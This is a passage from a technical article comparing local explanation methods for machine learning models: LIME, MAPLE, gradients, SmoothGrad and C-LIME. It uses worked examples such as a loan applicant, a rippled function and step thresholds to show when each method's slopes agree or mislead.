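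A word's coefficient is then roughly proportional to the average output for copies that contain the word minus the average output for copies that contain some other typical word. Mardaoui and Garreau checked this on a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words large coefficients and the other words coefficients near zero. They also found a case where the coefficient of "came" was negative when σ was near 0.1 and positive when σ was above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose σ.

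Ribeiro and colleagues used word coefficients to examine a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The coefficients pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

A table of numbers has no parts to delete, so LIME divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). The component for income is "this applicant's income is in the same bin as Bob's". To create a copy, LIME picks a random bin for each feature and then draws a value within that bin.

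The resulting coefficient measures a difference between bins rather than a slope. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for a linear model it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the average of the input's own bin and the average of the other bins. Suppose the average incomes in the four bins are 15, 28, 40 and 65 thousand euros, and Bob's 30 falls in the second. His coefficient is 2 × (28 − 40) = −24, whereas the gradient with respect to income is +2. Both are correct. Bob's income lowers his score by 24 points compared with applicants from the other three bins, but this does not mean that more income would hurt him, since each extra thousand euros would raise his score by 2.

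The coefficient can also fall to nearly zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model's prediction for an input near the centre of the data, with each feature spread evenly between −10 and 10. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but with five, the average of the middle bin equalled the average of the other four, and all the coefficients were nearly zero whatever the model's weights.

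This default neighbourhood is only loosely local. The copies depend on which bins Bob falls in and not on where he is within them, so everyone in the same bins gets the same explanation, apart from the random variation between runs. The package's documentation gives the default σ as 0.75 × √d. With that value, a copy that differs from Bob's bin on every feature still has 0.41 times the weight of a copy that matches him on all of them. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75d), which makes the figure 0.51.)

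*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two authors, notes that binning destroys the obvious link between LIME and the gradient. A user can restore much of that link by turning off binning and selecting the option to centre the samples on x. These settings bring LIME close to C-LIME, the simplified version for continuous features.

### MAPLE's algorithm

Plumb and colleagues replace LIME's artificial copies with the training data. MAPLE runs the model on each of the n training points xᵢ, records the outputs yᵢ = f(xᵢ), and fits a random forest to them. Each tree in the forest sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by a series of questions such as "is income below 32?". Training points that often share a leaf with x are the ones the forest treats as similar to x for the purpose of predicting f. With T trees, the weight of training point xᵢ is

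w(xᵢ, x) = (1/T) Σₜ cₜ(xᵢ, x) / numₜ(x),

where cₜ(xᵢ, x) is 1 if xᵢ and x share a leaf of tree t and 0 otherwise, and numₜ(x) is the number of training points in that leaf. Each tree thus divides a total weight of 1/T equally among the points in x's leaf.

The forest also selects features. The first question in a tree, its root split, is the one that best separates high outputs from low ones among the options the tree considered. MAPLE gives feature j the score

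sⱼ = Σₜ 1{splitₜ = j} rₜ,

where splitₜ is the feature used at the root of tree t and rₜ is the amount by which that split reduces the variance of the outputs. MAPLE keeps the m features with the highest scores, trying each possible m and choosing the one that gives the most accurate predictions on held-out data. The last step is a weighted least-squares regression,

β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy.

Each row of Z contains a constant and the m chosen features for one training point, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. The entries of β are the surrogate's coefficients.

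This can be done by hand with four training points and three trees. Let the model be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁², which does not depend on x₂, and let the training points be A = (1, 0), B = (2, 1), C = (3, 0) and D = (4, 5). The input to explain is x = (2.2, 1). The first tree splits at x₁ = 2.5, which puts x in a leaf with A and B. The second splits at x₁ = 3.5 and then at x₁ = 1.5, which puts x with B and C. The third splits at x₂ = 3, which puts x with A, B and C.

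| Point | x₁ | Output | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8/18 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is the average of the three tree columns. D never shares a leaf with x and drops out.

The first two trees split on x₁ at the root, which reduces the variance of the outputs by 25 and 24.1, so x₁ scores 49.1. The third tree splits on x₂ at the root, which reduces the variance by 24.1, so x₂ scores 24.1. The model ignores x₂, but x₂ still scores high because D happens to have both the largest output and the largest x₂.

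Suppose the error on held-out data is lowest when only x₁ is kept. The weights are symmetric around B, so the slope of the fitted line is (9 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 4. The line passes through the weighted average output, 82/18 or about 4.56, at x₁ = 2, which gives g(x) = 4x₁ − 3.44. In MAPLE's explanation, the output therefore rises by 4 per unit of x₁ and does not depend on x₂. The true slope at x is 4.4.

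Without feature selection, the regression would have three unknowns and three points with non-zero weight. It would fit those points perfectly with 4x₁ − x₂ − 3, which gives x₂ a coefficient of −1 even though x₂ has no effect.

### Specified and learned neighbourhoods

LIME's neighbourhood follows from rules chosen before seeing the model, which set how to divide the input, how to sample and how fast the weights fall with distance. MAPLE's neighbourhood depends on the model. Its trees rarely split on a feature that doesn't affect the outputs, so the neighbourhood extends far along that feature. Where the outputs change quickly, the trees split often and the neighbourhood stays narrow. The user doesn't have to set a kernel width σ, although leaf size plays a similar role. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that locality is a modelling assumption about which changes to the input are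 relevant, not only a matter of distance.

By default, LIME runs the model 1,000 times for each image it explains, or 5,000 times for each text or table row. MAPLE runs the model once on each training point and can then explain any number of inputs without running it again. But MAPLE needs suitable training data, and it gives no information about the model where there are no data.

Real data have the advantage of being plausible. By default, LIME samples each feature of tabular data independently, even if the features are strongly correlated in the training data, so it may run the model on combinations of values that no applicant has. The model's outputs at such points can be arbitrary, but they still influence LIME's coefficients.

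But correlated data can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose every applicant in the training data owes exactly 10 thousand euros less than he earns, as Bob does. For these applicants, the lender's formula 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1 reduces to 29 − income. If MAPLE keeps only income, its surrogate fits the data perfectly with a coefficient of −1. But if Bob earned more and his debt stayed the same, his score would rise by 2 for every extra thousand euros. Adding debt to the regression would not help, because the two features never vary separately in the data. Independent sampling creates cases where they do, so the effect of each feature can be measured. Correlations in real data are seldom perfect, but the less two features vary independently, the less reliably MAPLE can separate their effects.

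Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, make the opposite complaint, that LIME and similar methods largely ignore the structure of the training data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. LIME gives both sensors equally large coefficients, although the second carries no information about the signal by itself. The paper's method, PatternLocal, starts from a surrogate such as LIME's, then uses real data near x to measure how each feature varies with the surrogate's output. In this example, the noise sensor's score falls to zero.

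LIME is right about how the model responds, because changing the second reading does change the output, but PatternLocal is the better guide to where the signal is. Using real data is not enough to get PatternLocal's answer, because MAPLE's regression would also return 1 and −1 if it kept both sensors.

MAPLE's weights can also help decide which explanation applies to a new input. This is useful when someone wants an overview of a model from a few representative explanations rather than thousands of separate ones. Plumb and colleagues propose checking how likely the new input is under each explanation's weighted distribution of training points. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) instead select a small set of surrogates that together predict the model's outputs well, and match each data point to the surrogate with the lowest error there. On many problems, five surrogates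 were enough to imitate the model faithfully.

### Detecting abrupt jumps

Both kinds of neighbourhood cause problems where a model's output jumps. For example, a lender might approve everyone who earns at least 32 thousand euros and refuse everyone else. LIME's samples fall on both sides of this threshold, so a line fitted to them wrongly suggests that Bob's prospects improve gradually with income. MAPLE's trees split at the threshold, because no other split separates the outputs as well, so Bob shares his leaves only with applicants who earn less than 32 thousand. They are all refused, so the coefficient of income is zero, even though earning another two thousand euros would get Bob the loan.

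A zero coefficient from MAPLE can therefore mean that the feature has no effect, or that it has a large effect at a nearby threshold. Plumb and colleagues distinguish the two by looking at where the heavily weighted training points lie. If Bob earns 30 and his neighbours earn between 12 and 32, he is close to the edge of his neighbourhood, which suggests that the output changes abruptly just beyond that edge.

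If the neighbours are evenly spread around the input, a second check is to move the feature across its whole range and record the neighbourhood at each value. Plumb and colleagues demonstrate this on data from three functions of a single feature:

- For a straight line, the neighbourhoods had roughly the same width everywhere, were usually centred on the input and moved smoothly along with it.
- For a steep transition between two flat stretches, they were wide on the flat parts and narrow on the slope. They fell into two separate ranges, with one intermediate range on the transition.
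- For a step function, they were wide and off-centre, and almost none extended across a step. As the input crossed a step, the neighbourhood switched abruptly from one range to the next.

LIME's default output contains no comparable signal, because LIME samples without regard to where the model jumps. MAPLE's check is less conclusive on its own than these examples suggest, because an input at the extreme of the data also has all its neighbours on one side, whether or not the model jumps there. The second check requires realistic values for the other features at every step, which is hard if there are many of them.

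### Comparisons of the two methods

Plumb and colleagues compared LIME and MAPLE in 2018 on support vector regressions, which are smooth non-linear models, trained on eight datasets from the UCI repository. They fitted MAPLE to the regression's predictions and ran 25 trials. To score an explanation, they drew test points from a Gaussian of width 0.1 around the input and measured how well the surrogate predicted the model's outputs there.

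On the Housing dataset, MAPLE's error was 44% lower than LIME's (0.206 compared with 0.366). LIME had the lower average error on the Crimes dataset, but the difference was not statistically significant. But when Plumb and colleagues widened the Gaussian to 0.25, LIME did better on the three datasets with the most features.

One possible reason is that a wider Gaussian takes the test points much further from the data when there are many features. With 100 features, a typical test point is about 1 unit from the input at width 0.1 and about 2.5 units away at width 0.25. The Gaussian also moves each feature independently, so the test points break the correlations in the training data, and MAPLE has only that data to learn from. The experiment supports MAPLE for small changes to the input, but it doesn't establish that a learned neighbourhood is better in general.

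MAPLE can also make predictions itself when trained on the true labels instead of another model's outputs. Plumb and colleagues found it at least as accurate as a random forest on several UCI datasets. In this setting, the local surrogate produces the prediction it explains, so it matches that prediction exactly. It may not match MAPLE's predictions at nearby inputs, because MAPLE fits a new surrogate at every point.

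More recent work has mostly changed the surrogate rather than the neighbourhood. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list fifteen versions of LIME, including the original and their own. Ten use some form of linear surrogate, and MAPLE is not on the list. Their version fits a decision tree to LIME's samples, converts it into an equivalent small neural network and adjusts that network to match the model more closely. On several tabular datasets, it predicted the model's outputs more accurately than linear and ordinary tree surrogates did.

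*SymTorch* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a mathematical formula found by search. The formula was considerably more accurate than LIME on new points from the same neighbourhood, in tests on five inputs from each of eight tabular datasets. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also tests local surrogates on new points, using 50,000 generated within a fixed radius of the input.

The improvement in *SymTorch* is probably real, because testing on new points guards against a surrogate that has memorised its samples, although five inputs per dataset is a small sample. However, a curved formula or a tree of soft decisions no longer gives Bob a single number for income. Using a more flexible surrogate also doesn't settle which inputs it should fit. It could reproduce the jump at 32 thousand euros if the samples covered both sides, but MAPLE's neighbourhood contains only refused applicants,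 so a surrogate fitted to it would again show that income has no effect.

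## How a tangent differs from a line fitted over a neighbourhood

A gradient gives the model's slope at one point. A neighbourhood explainer gives the slope of the line that best matches the model's outputs over a region. Someone has to choose the width of that region, unless the method learns it from data, as MAPLE does.

Both explanations amount to a straight line, or its flat equivalent when there are several features. The tangent approximation at x is

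t(x′) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x′ − x),

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient. The fitted line is instead the one with the smallest average squared error over the neighbourhood. With one feature and a neighbourhood of width σ centred on x, its slope is

E[(x′ − x) f(x′)] / σ².

This average includes outputs from the whole neighbourhood, and the fitted line need not pass through f(x).

### The case against the tangent

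Plumb and colleagues compare the two because some earlier methods for training explainable models, including the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, treat the tangent as the explanation. A tangent is easier to obtain than a fitted line, so they ask why anyone should sample a neighbourhood at all. Both versions of their paper give the same answer:

1. The tangent depends only on f and x.
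2. The user therefore cannot adjust it to the size of change that matters to them.
3. Its fidelity and stability over a given neighbourhood therefore depend entirely on the function that the model happened to learn.

Plumb and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wavy curve, its tangents at x = 0.4 and x = 0.5, and a line fitted over the whole interval from 0 to 1. The two tangents have very different slopes, although the points are close together, and both soon diverge from the curve. The local waves affect the fitted line much less. The 2019 version of the paper describes the tangents as unfaithful outside an "infinitesimal" neighbourhood, which the 2020 version changes to a "small" one. The later wording is better because the tangent to a smooth curve is accurate over more than an infinitesimal region. The disagreement is about whether that region is large enough to be useful.

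The first two steps hold for the plain gradient, although averaging gradients over random points around x lets the user choose a width again. The third step is true but also applies partly to fitted lines, because no straight line can follow a sharply curved function over a wide region. With a fitted line, though, the user can respond by choosing a narrower region, which the plain gradient doesn't allow.

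Neighbourhood fidelity also favours the fitted line, because the fit minimises the error that neighbourhood fidelity measures. A tangent can only do better over the same neighbourhood if the fit used too few samples or had to leave out features. It is therefore more useful to ask how much worse the tangent is, which depends on the function.

### A straight line with a ripple

Take the function

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x).

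The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) rises by 1 per unit of x overall, with a ripple of height 0.1 that repeats every 0.126 units. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which is 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 0.063, half a ripple away. Someone given the gradient at both points would conclude that raising x sharply increases the output at the first and sharply reduces it at the second. Over several ripples, however, the output rises by about 1 per unit from either point.

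For a Gaussian neighbourhood around x = 0, the fitted slope is 1 + 5 exp(−1250σ²). The table compares the fitted line with the tangent at four widths.

| Width σ | Tangent's slope | Fitted slope | Tangent's mean squared error | Fitted line's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 5.41 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 4.03 | 0.0022 | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.255 | 0.005 |

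At width 0.1, the tangent's error is about fifty times the fitted line's. Even a flat line at zero has an error of 0.015, much lower than the tangent's. The tangent can have a larger error than a flat line at the average output, but a line fitted with a constant term cannot, because that flat line is one of the candidates for the fit.

At width 0.01, both errors are tiny, and the tangent accounts for 98% of the variation in the outputs. The gradient of 6 is therefore a good explanation for changes of 0.01 but a bad one for changes of 0.1.

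The width also determines whether the fitted line is stable. At width 0.1, the fitted slope is 1.00 at both x = 0 and x = 0.063. At width 0.01, it is 5.41 at the first point and −3.41 at the second, so the sign reverses as it does for the gradient. Fitting a line removes the effect of the ripple only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to cover it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a general version of the problem. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output at x did not. If the user knows that the model is exactly linear, the gradient is informative, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. But if the model may deviate from a straight line by even a tiny amount, the gradient is uninformative, because changing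 the function in a very small region around x can give it a different slope there without changing its predictions on the sample.

Günther and colleagues show that limiting the size of the gradient does not solve this, but also limiting how fast the gradient changes does. The second derivative of the rippled function never exceeds 250 in absolute value. Someone who knew this and was told that the slope at x = 0 is 6 could infer that the function is increasing everywhere within 6/250 = 0.024 of that point.

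A small ripple in a model's output can change the slope of the tangent by any amount, but it has a limited effect on the slope of a line fitted over a neighbourhood. If the ripple's height is at most ε and the neighbourhood is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the fitted slope changes by at most about 0.8ε/σ. For example, a ripple of height 0.01 changes the slope fitted over a neighbourhood with σ = 0.1 by at most about 0.08.

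These examples do not show how often trained models behave this way. Garreau and Mardaoui examined one real network, the image classifier Inception V3, and recorded its output along a straight line from a photograph to the version in which LIME has replaced every superpixel. The output varied so much that they warn against building a linear approximation from the gradient at either end.

### A quadratic function

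The rippled function is a severe case because its slope reverses within a short distance. On a quadratic function, the tangent and the fitted line have the same slope if the neighbourhood is a Gaussian centred on x with the same width in every direction.

Write δ for the step from x to a nearby point, g for the gradient at x and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

f(x + δ) = f(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

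The last term, the curvature, has the same value at δ and −δ, so it doesn't tilt the best-fitting line. The fitted slope therefore equals g at every width.

The lines differ only in height. The average of the curvature term is ½σ² tr(H), where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The fitted line includes this average in its constant, but the tangent does not. The mean squared errors are

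- tangent: (σ⁴/4)(tr(H)² + 2 tr(H²))
- fitted line: (σ⁴/2) tr(H²)

The tangent's error is the whole curvature term, so its mean squared error is the variance of that term plus the square of its average. The fitted line's constant removes the average, so the line's mean squared error is only the variance.

For f(x) = x² at x = 3 with width 1, the tangent is 6x − 9 and the fitted line is 6x − 8. The tangent's error is 3 and the fitted line's is 2. The gap can be much larger with more features. If ten features all curve equally in the same direction and do not interact, the tangent's error is six times the fitted line's. If the curvatures cancel, as in x₁² − x₂², the two errors are equal.

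Someone like Bob, who looks only at the weights, would get the same explanation from both methods in all these cases. Two explanations can therefore have very different neighbourhood fidelity even if they agree on the effect of every feature and differ only in the constant.

The result holds only if the fitted line includes a constant. In the 2019 version, Plumb and colleagues give a formula for the error of the best line, but they leave out the constant. For x² at x = 3, a line without a constant has to pass through the origin, so its slope is 3.6 instead of 6 and its error is 8.4.

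It also requires a neighbourhood centred on x, which MAPLE does not guarantee. In the earlier worked example, MAPLE's weighted training points were centred at 2, so it returned the slope of x₁² there instead of at the input, 2.2.

### Choosing the width

One objection to fitted lines is that the width of the neighbourhood is arbitrary. The gradient has no such setting, so two people who differentiate the same output at the same input get the same answer. *s-LIME* (2022) argues that gradients are desirable because they have a well-defined meaning, each feature's contribution to the model's rate of change at x. It also shows that LIME's weighting can produce a slope far from the true gradient.

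Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, give an example in which a fitted line is misleading near a boundary:

f(x) = 2x₂² if x₁ > 0, and −x₂² otherwise.

At x₂ = 2, the output is 8 to the right of the boundary and −4 to the left. On the left, raising x₂ from 2 lowers the output. But a local linear fit gave x₂ a clearly positive coefficient when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, because the neighbourhood extended across the boundary, where raising x₂ increases the output more strongly than it lowers it on the left.

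The sign of that coefficient depends on the width. At x = (−0.1, 2), an ordinary least-squares fit over a Gaussian neighbourhood gives x₂ these coefficients:

| Width σ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.7 |
| 0.1 | −2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

The gradient at the same point is (0, −4). The −4 is correct for x₂, but the 0 for x₁ doesn't show that raising x₁ by slightly more than 0.1 would lift the output from −4 to 8. A line fitted over a narrow neighbourhood also misses this jump at the boundary, while one fitted over a wide neighbourhood captures it but can give x₂ the wrong sign.

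There is little agreement on how to choose the width. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* argues that LIME's default of 0.75 × √d, where d is the number of features, is too large to count as local. The default is 3.75 for a table with 25 features, whereas *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses LIME with a width of 0.1. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider the width especially hard to tune when there are many features.

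*Green LIME* (2025) points out that a highly non-linear model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but that choosing a reasonable width is difficult or impossible without knowing the model's shape. This is circular, because people usually want an explanation when they do not know that shape. Some methods choose the width automatically, such as OptiLIME, which looks for the best balance between fidelity and stability, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants. This makes the choice repeatable, but the width may be unrelated to the changes Bob could make.

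Plumb and colleagues count it in LIME's favour that a user can adjust its neighbourhood, but they left that neighbourhood at its default and measured fidelity over a Gaussian of width 0.1. Their experiments therefore don't test whether matching LIME's neighbourhood to the test neighbourhood improves the explanation. For the Housing network, LIME's error rose only slightly as they widened the test neighbourhood.

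The best reply to the objection is that stating a width at least specifies where the explanation should hold. Bob can ask for an explanation that covers changes of about two thousand euros, and anyone can then test it on changes of that size. A gradient has no stated range to test. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, support this reply with a theorem about the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over all inputs. If an explanation is accurate over one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least that large. For the rippled function, this means that every straight line has a squared error of at least 0.01 somewhere. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood.

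The theorem does not determine which neighbourhood to specify, but a user can compare several. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the explanation against the neighbourhood's width. They did this for a model of daily bicycle rentals, using a version of SHAP, a method that measures a feature's contribution by comparing the input with other data. For one hot day, temperature contributed positively when the day was compared with the whole dataset but negatively when it was compared with similar days. Both results are plausible, since warm weather generally encourages cycling but extreme heat may not. The data are consistent with this, as the correlation between temperature and rentals was 0.47 overall and −0.08 among days about as hot as the one in question.

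### Measuring where an explanation holds

One can measure how far from x an explanation remains accurate, instead of choosing a width first. This is useful for tangents too. Amoukou and Brunel note that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions. Its tangent at x is therefore exact throughout the region containing x, but the gradient doesn't show how far away the region's boundary is.

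*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that searches for the largest box around x in which an explanation's error stays below a chosen limit at every point. The algorithm runs the model at points inside a box. If the explanation is accurate enough at all of them, it tries a larger box; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. The guarantee is probabilistic because the algorithm can only check finitely many points. The method works with any explanation that predicts outputs, so it can assess a tangent or a fitted line.

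For the rippled function, the answer depends on how much error the user can accept:

| Largest acceptable error | Tangent at x = 0 (slope 6) holds up to | Line with slope 1 holds up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.030 from x | 0.010 from x |
| 0.1 | 0.039 from x | any distance |

A fitted line is not always a better choice than the tangent, even on the function that makes the tangent look worst. If the error must stay within 0.05, the tangent works over a larger region, because the fitted line, with slope 1, leaves out the ripple and soon exceeds that limit. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the fitted line works everywhere.

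Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their method on gradient-boosted trees and image networks, with explanations from LIME and SHAP. LIME's explanations typically held over much larger regions than SHAP's. On a credit dataset, they also reused each LIME explanation for other applicants within its region. Explaining the whole dataset this way took less than 20% of the model runs needed to apply LIME to each applicant separately.

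### Access and cost

Computing a gradient exactly requires the model's derivatives, which usually means having the model itself. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it by submitting test applications to Bob's lender. The auditor could also estimate the gradient of a smooth model by changing each feature slightly in turn, which takes d + 1 runs for d features. Bob's two features would need three runs, but a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph would need more than 150,000.

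With access to the model's derivatives, a gradient explanation needs only a single backward pass. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* runs the model 200 times for each LIME explanation, and LIME's defaults are higher. *Green LIME* warns that larger samples take meaningful amounts of time and energy when so many people use the method.

Plumb and colleagues put the work of fitting the line to m sampled points with d features at O(d³ + d²m), in addition to the m runs of the model. There must also be more points than features, because otherwise a linear function can generally match every sampled output exactly, even if it predicts new points badly. This is one reason LIME explains photographs by superpixels instead of fitting a coefficient to every pixel.

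Sampling also makes the fitted slope vary between runs, whereas the gradient is the same every time. For the rippled function at width 0.1, a slope fitted to 200 random points has a standard error of about 0.05, so repeated runs would mostly return slopes between 0.9 and 1.1.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues avoid rerunning the model for each width by keeping the same sampled points and changing only their weights. A narrow width then gives most of the weight to a few points, which makes the explanation more variable. Methods that draw new Gaussian samples for each width avoid this problem but have to run the model again each time.

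### Models built from trees

Even with full access to the model, the gradient isn't useful for a gradient-boosted ensemble. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes such an ensemble as a sum of leaf values, one from each tree, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with a random forest. Günther and colleagues show that a zero gradient at x rules out only a split that passes exactly through x, and gives no information about the model's predictions elsewhere.

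This is a serious limitation because tree-based models are common where people want explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos describe them as the preferred choice for tabular data in areas such as finance and healthcare, so Bob's lender may well use one.

Suppose the lender's ensemble adds 2 points to the score each time income passes a whole thousand euros. The score is then a step function of income, so its gradient with respect to income is zero for almost every applicant. A line fitted over a neighbourhood three thousand euros wide has a slope of almost exactly 2 points per thousand, which is what Bob needs to know. But if he earns 30,500 euros and the neighbourhood is only one hundred euros wide, almost none of the points in it reach the next step, and the fitted slope is also close to zero.

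Access to the trees still makes other kinds of explanation possible. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduces Tree SHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to compute SHAP values exactly. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees, the maximum number of leaves per tree and the square of the maximum depth, whereas a direct calculation takes exponential time. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* explains the difference between two applicants' scores by subtracting their leaf values tree by tree. Trees in which both applicants reach the same leaf contribute zero, and the other differences add up exactly to the gap between the scores. Both methods avoid sampling a neighbourhood, but neither gives a slope. Tree SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and the subtraction compares Bob with one other applicant.

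## When the two kinds of explanation coincide

If a model has no jumps, its average gradient over a Gaussian neighbourhood of any width equals the slope of the best-fitting line over the same neighbourhood. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) established this equality in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* for SmoothGrad, a gradient explainer, and C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME.

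### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Both methods draw random points a from a Gaussian centred on x. The covariance matrix Σ sets how far each feature varies and whether features vary together. In the simplest case, every feature varies independently with the same standard deviation σ.

SmoothGrad computes the model's gradient at each point and returns the average:

SG(x) = E[∇f(a)].

Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 to make saliency maps less noisy. The usual justification is that a gradient may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so its average over nearby points is more meaningful than its value at any single point.

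C-LIME runs the model at each point and fits a linear function to the outputs by ordinary least squares. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

E[(f(a) − w · a − b)²]

and returns w. Unlike standard LIME, it has no bins, no limit on the number of non-zero coefficients and no weighting by distance. The weighting is unnecessary because a Gaussian already puts more points close to x.

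SmoothGrad never uses the model's outputs and C-LIME never uses its derivatives. Even so, with the same Gaussian,

SG(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. The equality concerns averages over the whole Gaussian, so with a finite number of samples it holds only approximately.

### The proof

For C-LIME, the best constant makes the line's average output equal the model's, so b = E[f(a)] − w · x. It remains to choose w so that w · (a − x) is as close as possible to f(a) − E[f(a)]. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

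Σw = cov(a, f(a)),

and multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives the formula. Nothing in this step requires the distribution to be Gaussian.

For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which turns an average derivative into a covariance. With one feature, the Gaussian density p has the property that p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ². Integration by parts then moves the derivative from f to p:

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a)p(a) da = −∫ f(a)p′(a) da = E[(a − x)f(a)]/σ².

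The boundary terms vanish as long as f grows more slowly than the Gaussian's tails shrink. The result is the formula for the slope of a fitted line. With several features, the same argument applies to each.

The rippled function x + 0.1 sin(50x) confirms this. Its gradient is 1 + 5 cos(50x), and the average of that gradient over a Gaussian around x = 0 is

1 + 5 exp(−(50σ)²/2).

This equals the slope of the fitted line at every width. For example, both are 5.41 at width 0.01 and 1.00 at width 0.1. As the width shrinks to zero, both values approach 6, the gradient at the point itself.

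For models without jumps, the choice between differentiating and sampling depends on access to the model and the computation required, while the width of the neighbourhood determines the explanation. An outside auditor can estimate the averaged gradient with C-LIME, and the lender's own engineers can get the same weights from SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad returns a slope but no constant, so it does not predict outputs by itself. The line with that slope and height E[f(a)] at x is the best-fitting line. Using f(x) as the height instead would bring back the error in the constant that made the tangent worse than the fitted line on a quadratic function.

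### Where the equality fails

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, and their version of Stein's lemma requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average. This condition is too weak. A step function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 from zero upwards satisfies it. The derivative is 0 everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad returns 0 at every width σ, while a line fitted around the step has a slope of about 0.4/σ, or 4 when σ is 0.1. Integration by parts fails here because the function rises only at the jump, where it has no derivative.

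Each jump in the model's output adds its height, multiplied by the Gaussian density there, to the slope that C-LIME fits, but adds nothing to the average gradient that SmoothGrad computes. Suppose Bob earns 30 thousand euros, his lender approves everyone who earns at least 32 thousand, and the neighbourhood has a standard deviation of 2 thousand. C-LIME then gives income a slope of 0.12 per thousand euros, while SmoothGrad gives it 0.

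Kinks, unlike jumps, do not make the two methods differ, so the theorem covers ReLU networks. Ensembles of decision trees change only by jumps, so SmoothGrad always returns zero for them. If SmoothGrad and C-LIME still differ at the same width after many samples, and the code is correct, the model probably has jumps.

The sampling distribution must also be Gaussian. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 gives an average gradient of 3 and a fitted slope of 3. A uniform distribution with the same standard deviation also gives an average gradient of 3, but its fitted slope is 1.8. With one feature and no jumps in f, a fitted slope is always a weighted average of gradients, but the weights match the sampling density only when that density is Gaussian. For a uniform distribution, the weights are largest in the middle, where x³ is flattest.

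Gaussian noise makes sense only for continuous features, so *s-LIME*, a variant of LIME that samples from a continuous neighbourhood, cannot handle text.

Even on continuous features, standard LIME's coefficients do not approach the gradient as its width σ shrinks. *s-LIME* gives the example of a random forest trained on a wine dataset. With binning turned off and σ set to 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero. LIME draws its samples before it applies the weights, so at this narrow width almost all the weight fell on the original input, leaving nothing to fit. C-LIME and *s-LIME* avoid this by drawing samples closer to the input, so for a smooth model their slopes approach the gradient.

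Penalties on the coefficients also break the equality, though some do so harmlessly. Suppose the average gradient is (2, −3, 0.1) and σ = 1. A ridge penalty equal to the sum of squared coefficients halves every coefficient, giving (1, −1.5, 0.05), and so preserves their proportions. A Lasso penalty equal to the sum of absolute values moves each coefficient towards zero by 0.5, stopping at zero. This gives (1.5, −2.5, 0), which drops the third feature from the explanation even though the model responds to it.

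### How many samples each method needs

Agarwal and colleagues also calculate how many samples are enough to bring each method within a distance ε of its exact answer, with probability at least 1 − δ. If M is the greatest length of the gradient, the number for SmoothGrad is

n ≥ C (M/ε)² ln(d/δ).

For C-LIME, on a model with outputs between −1 and 1, it is

n ≥ C d ln(d/δ) / m²,

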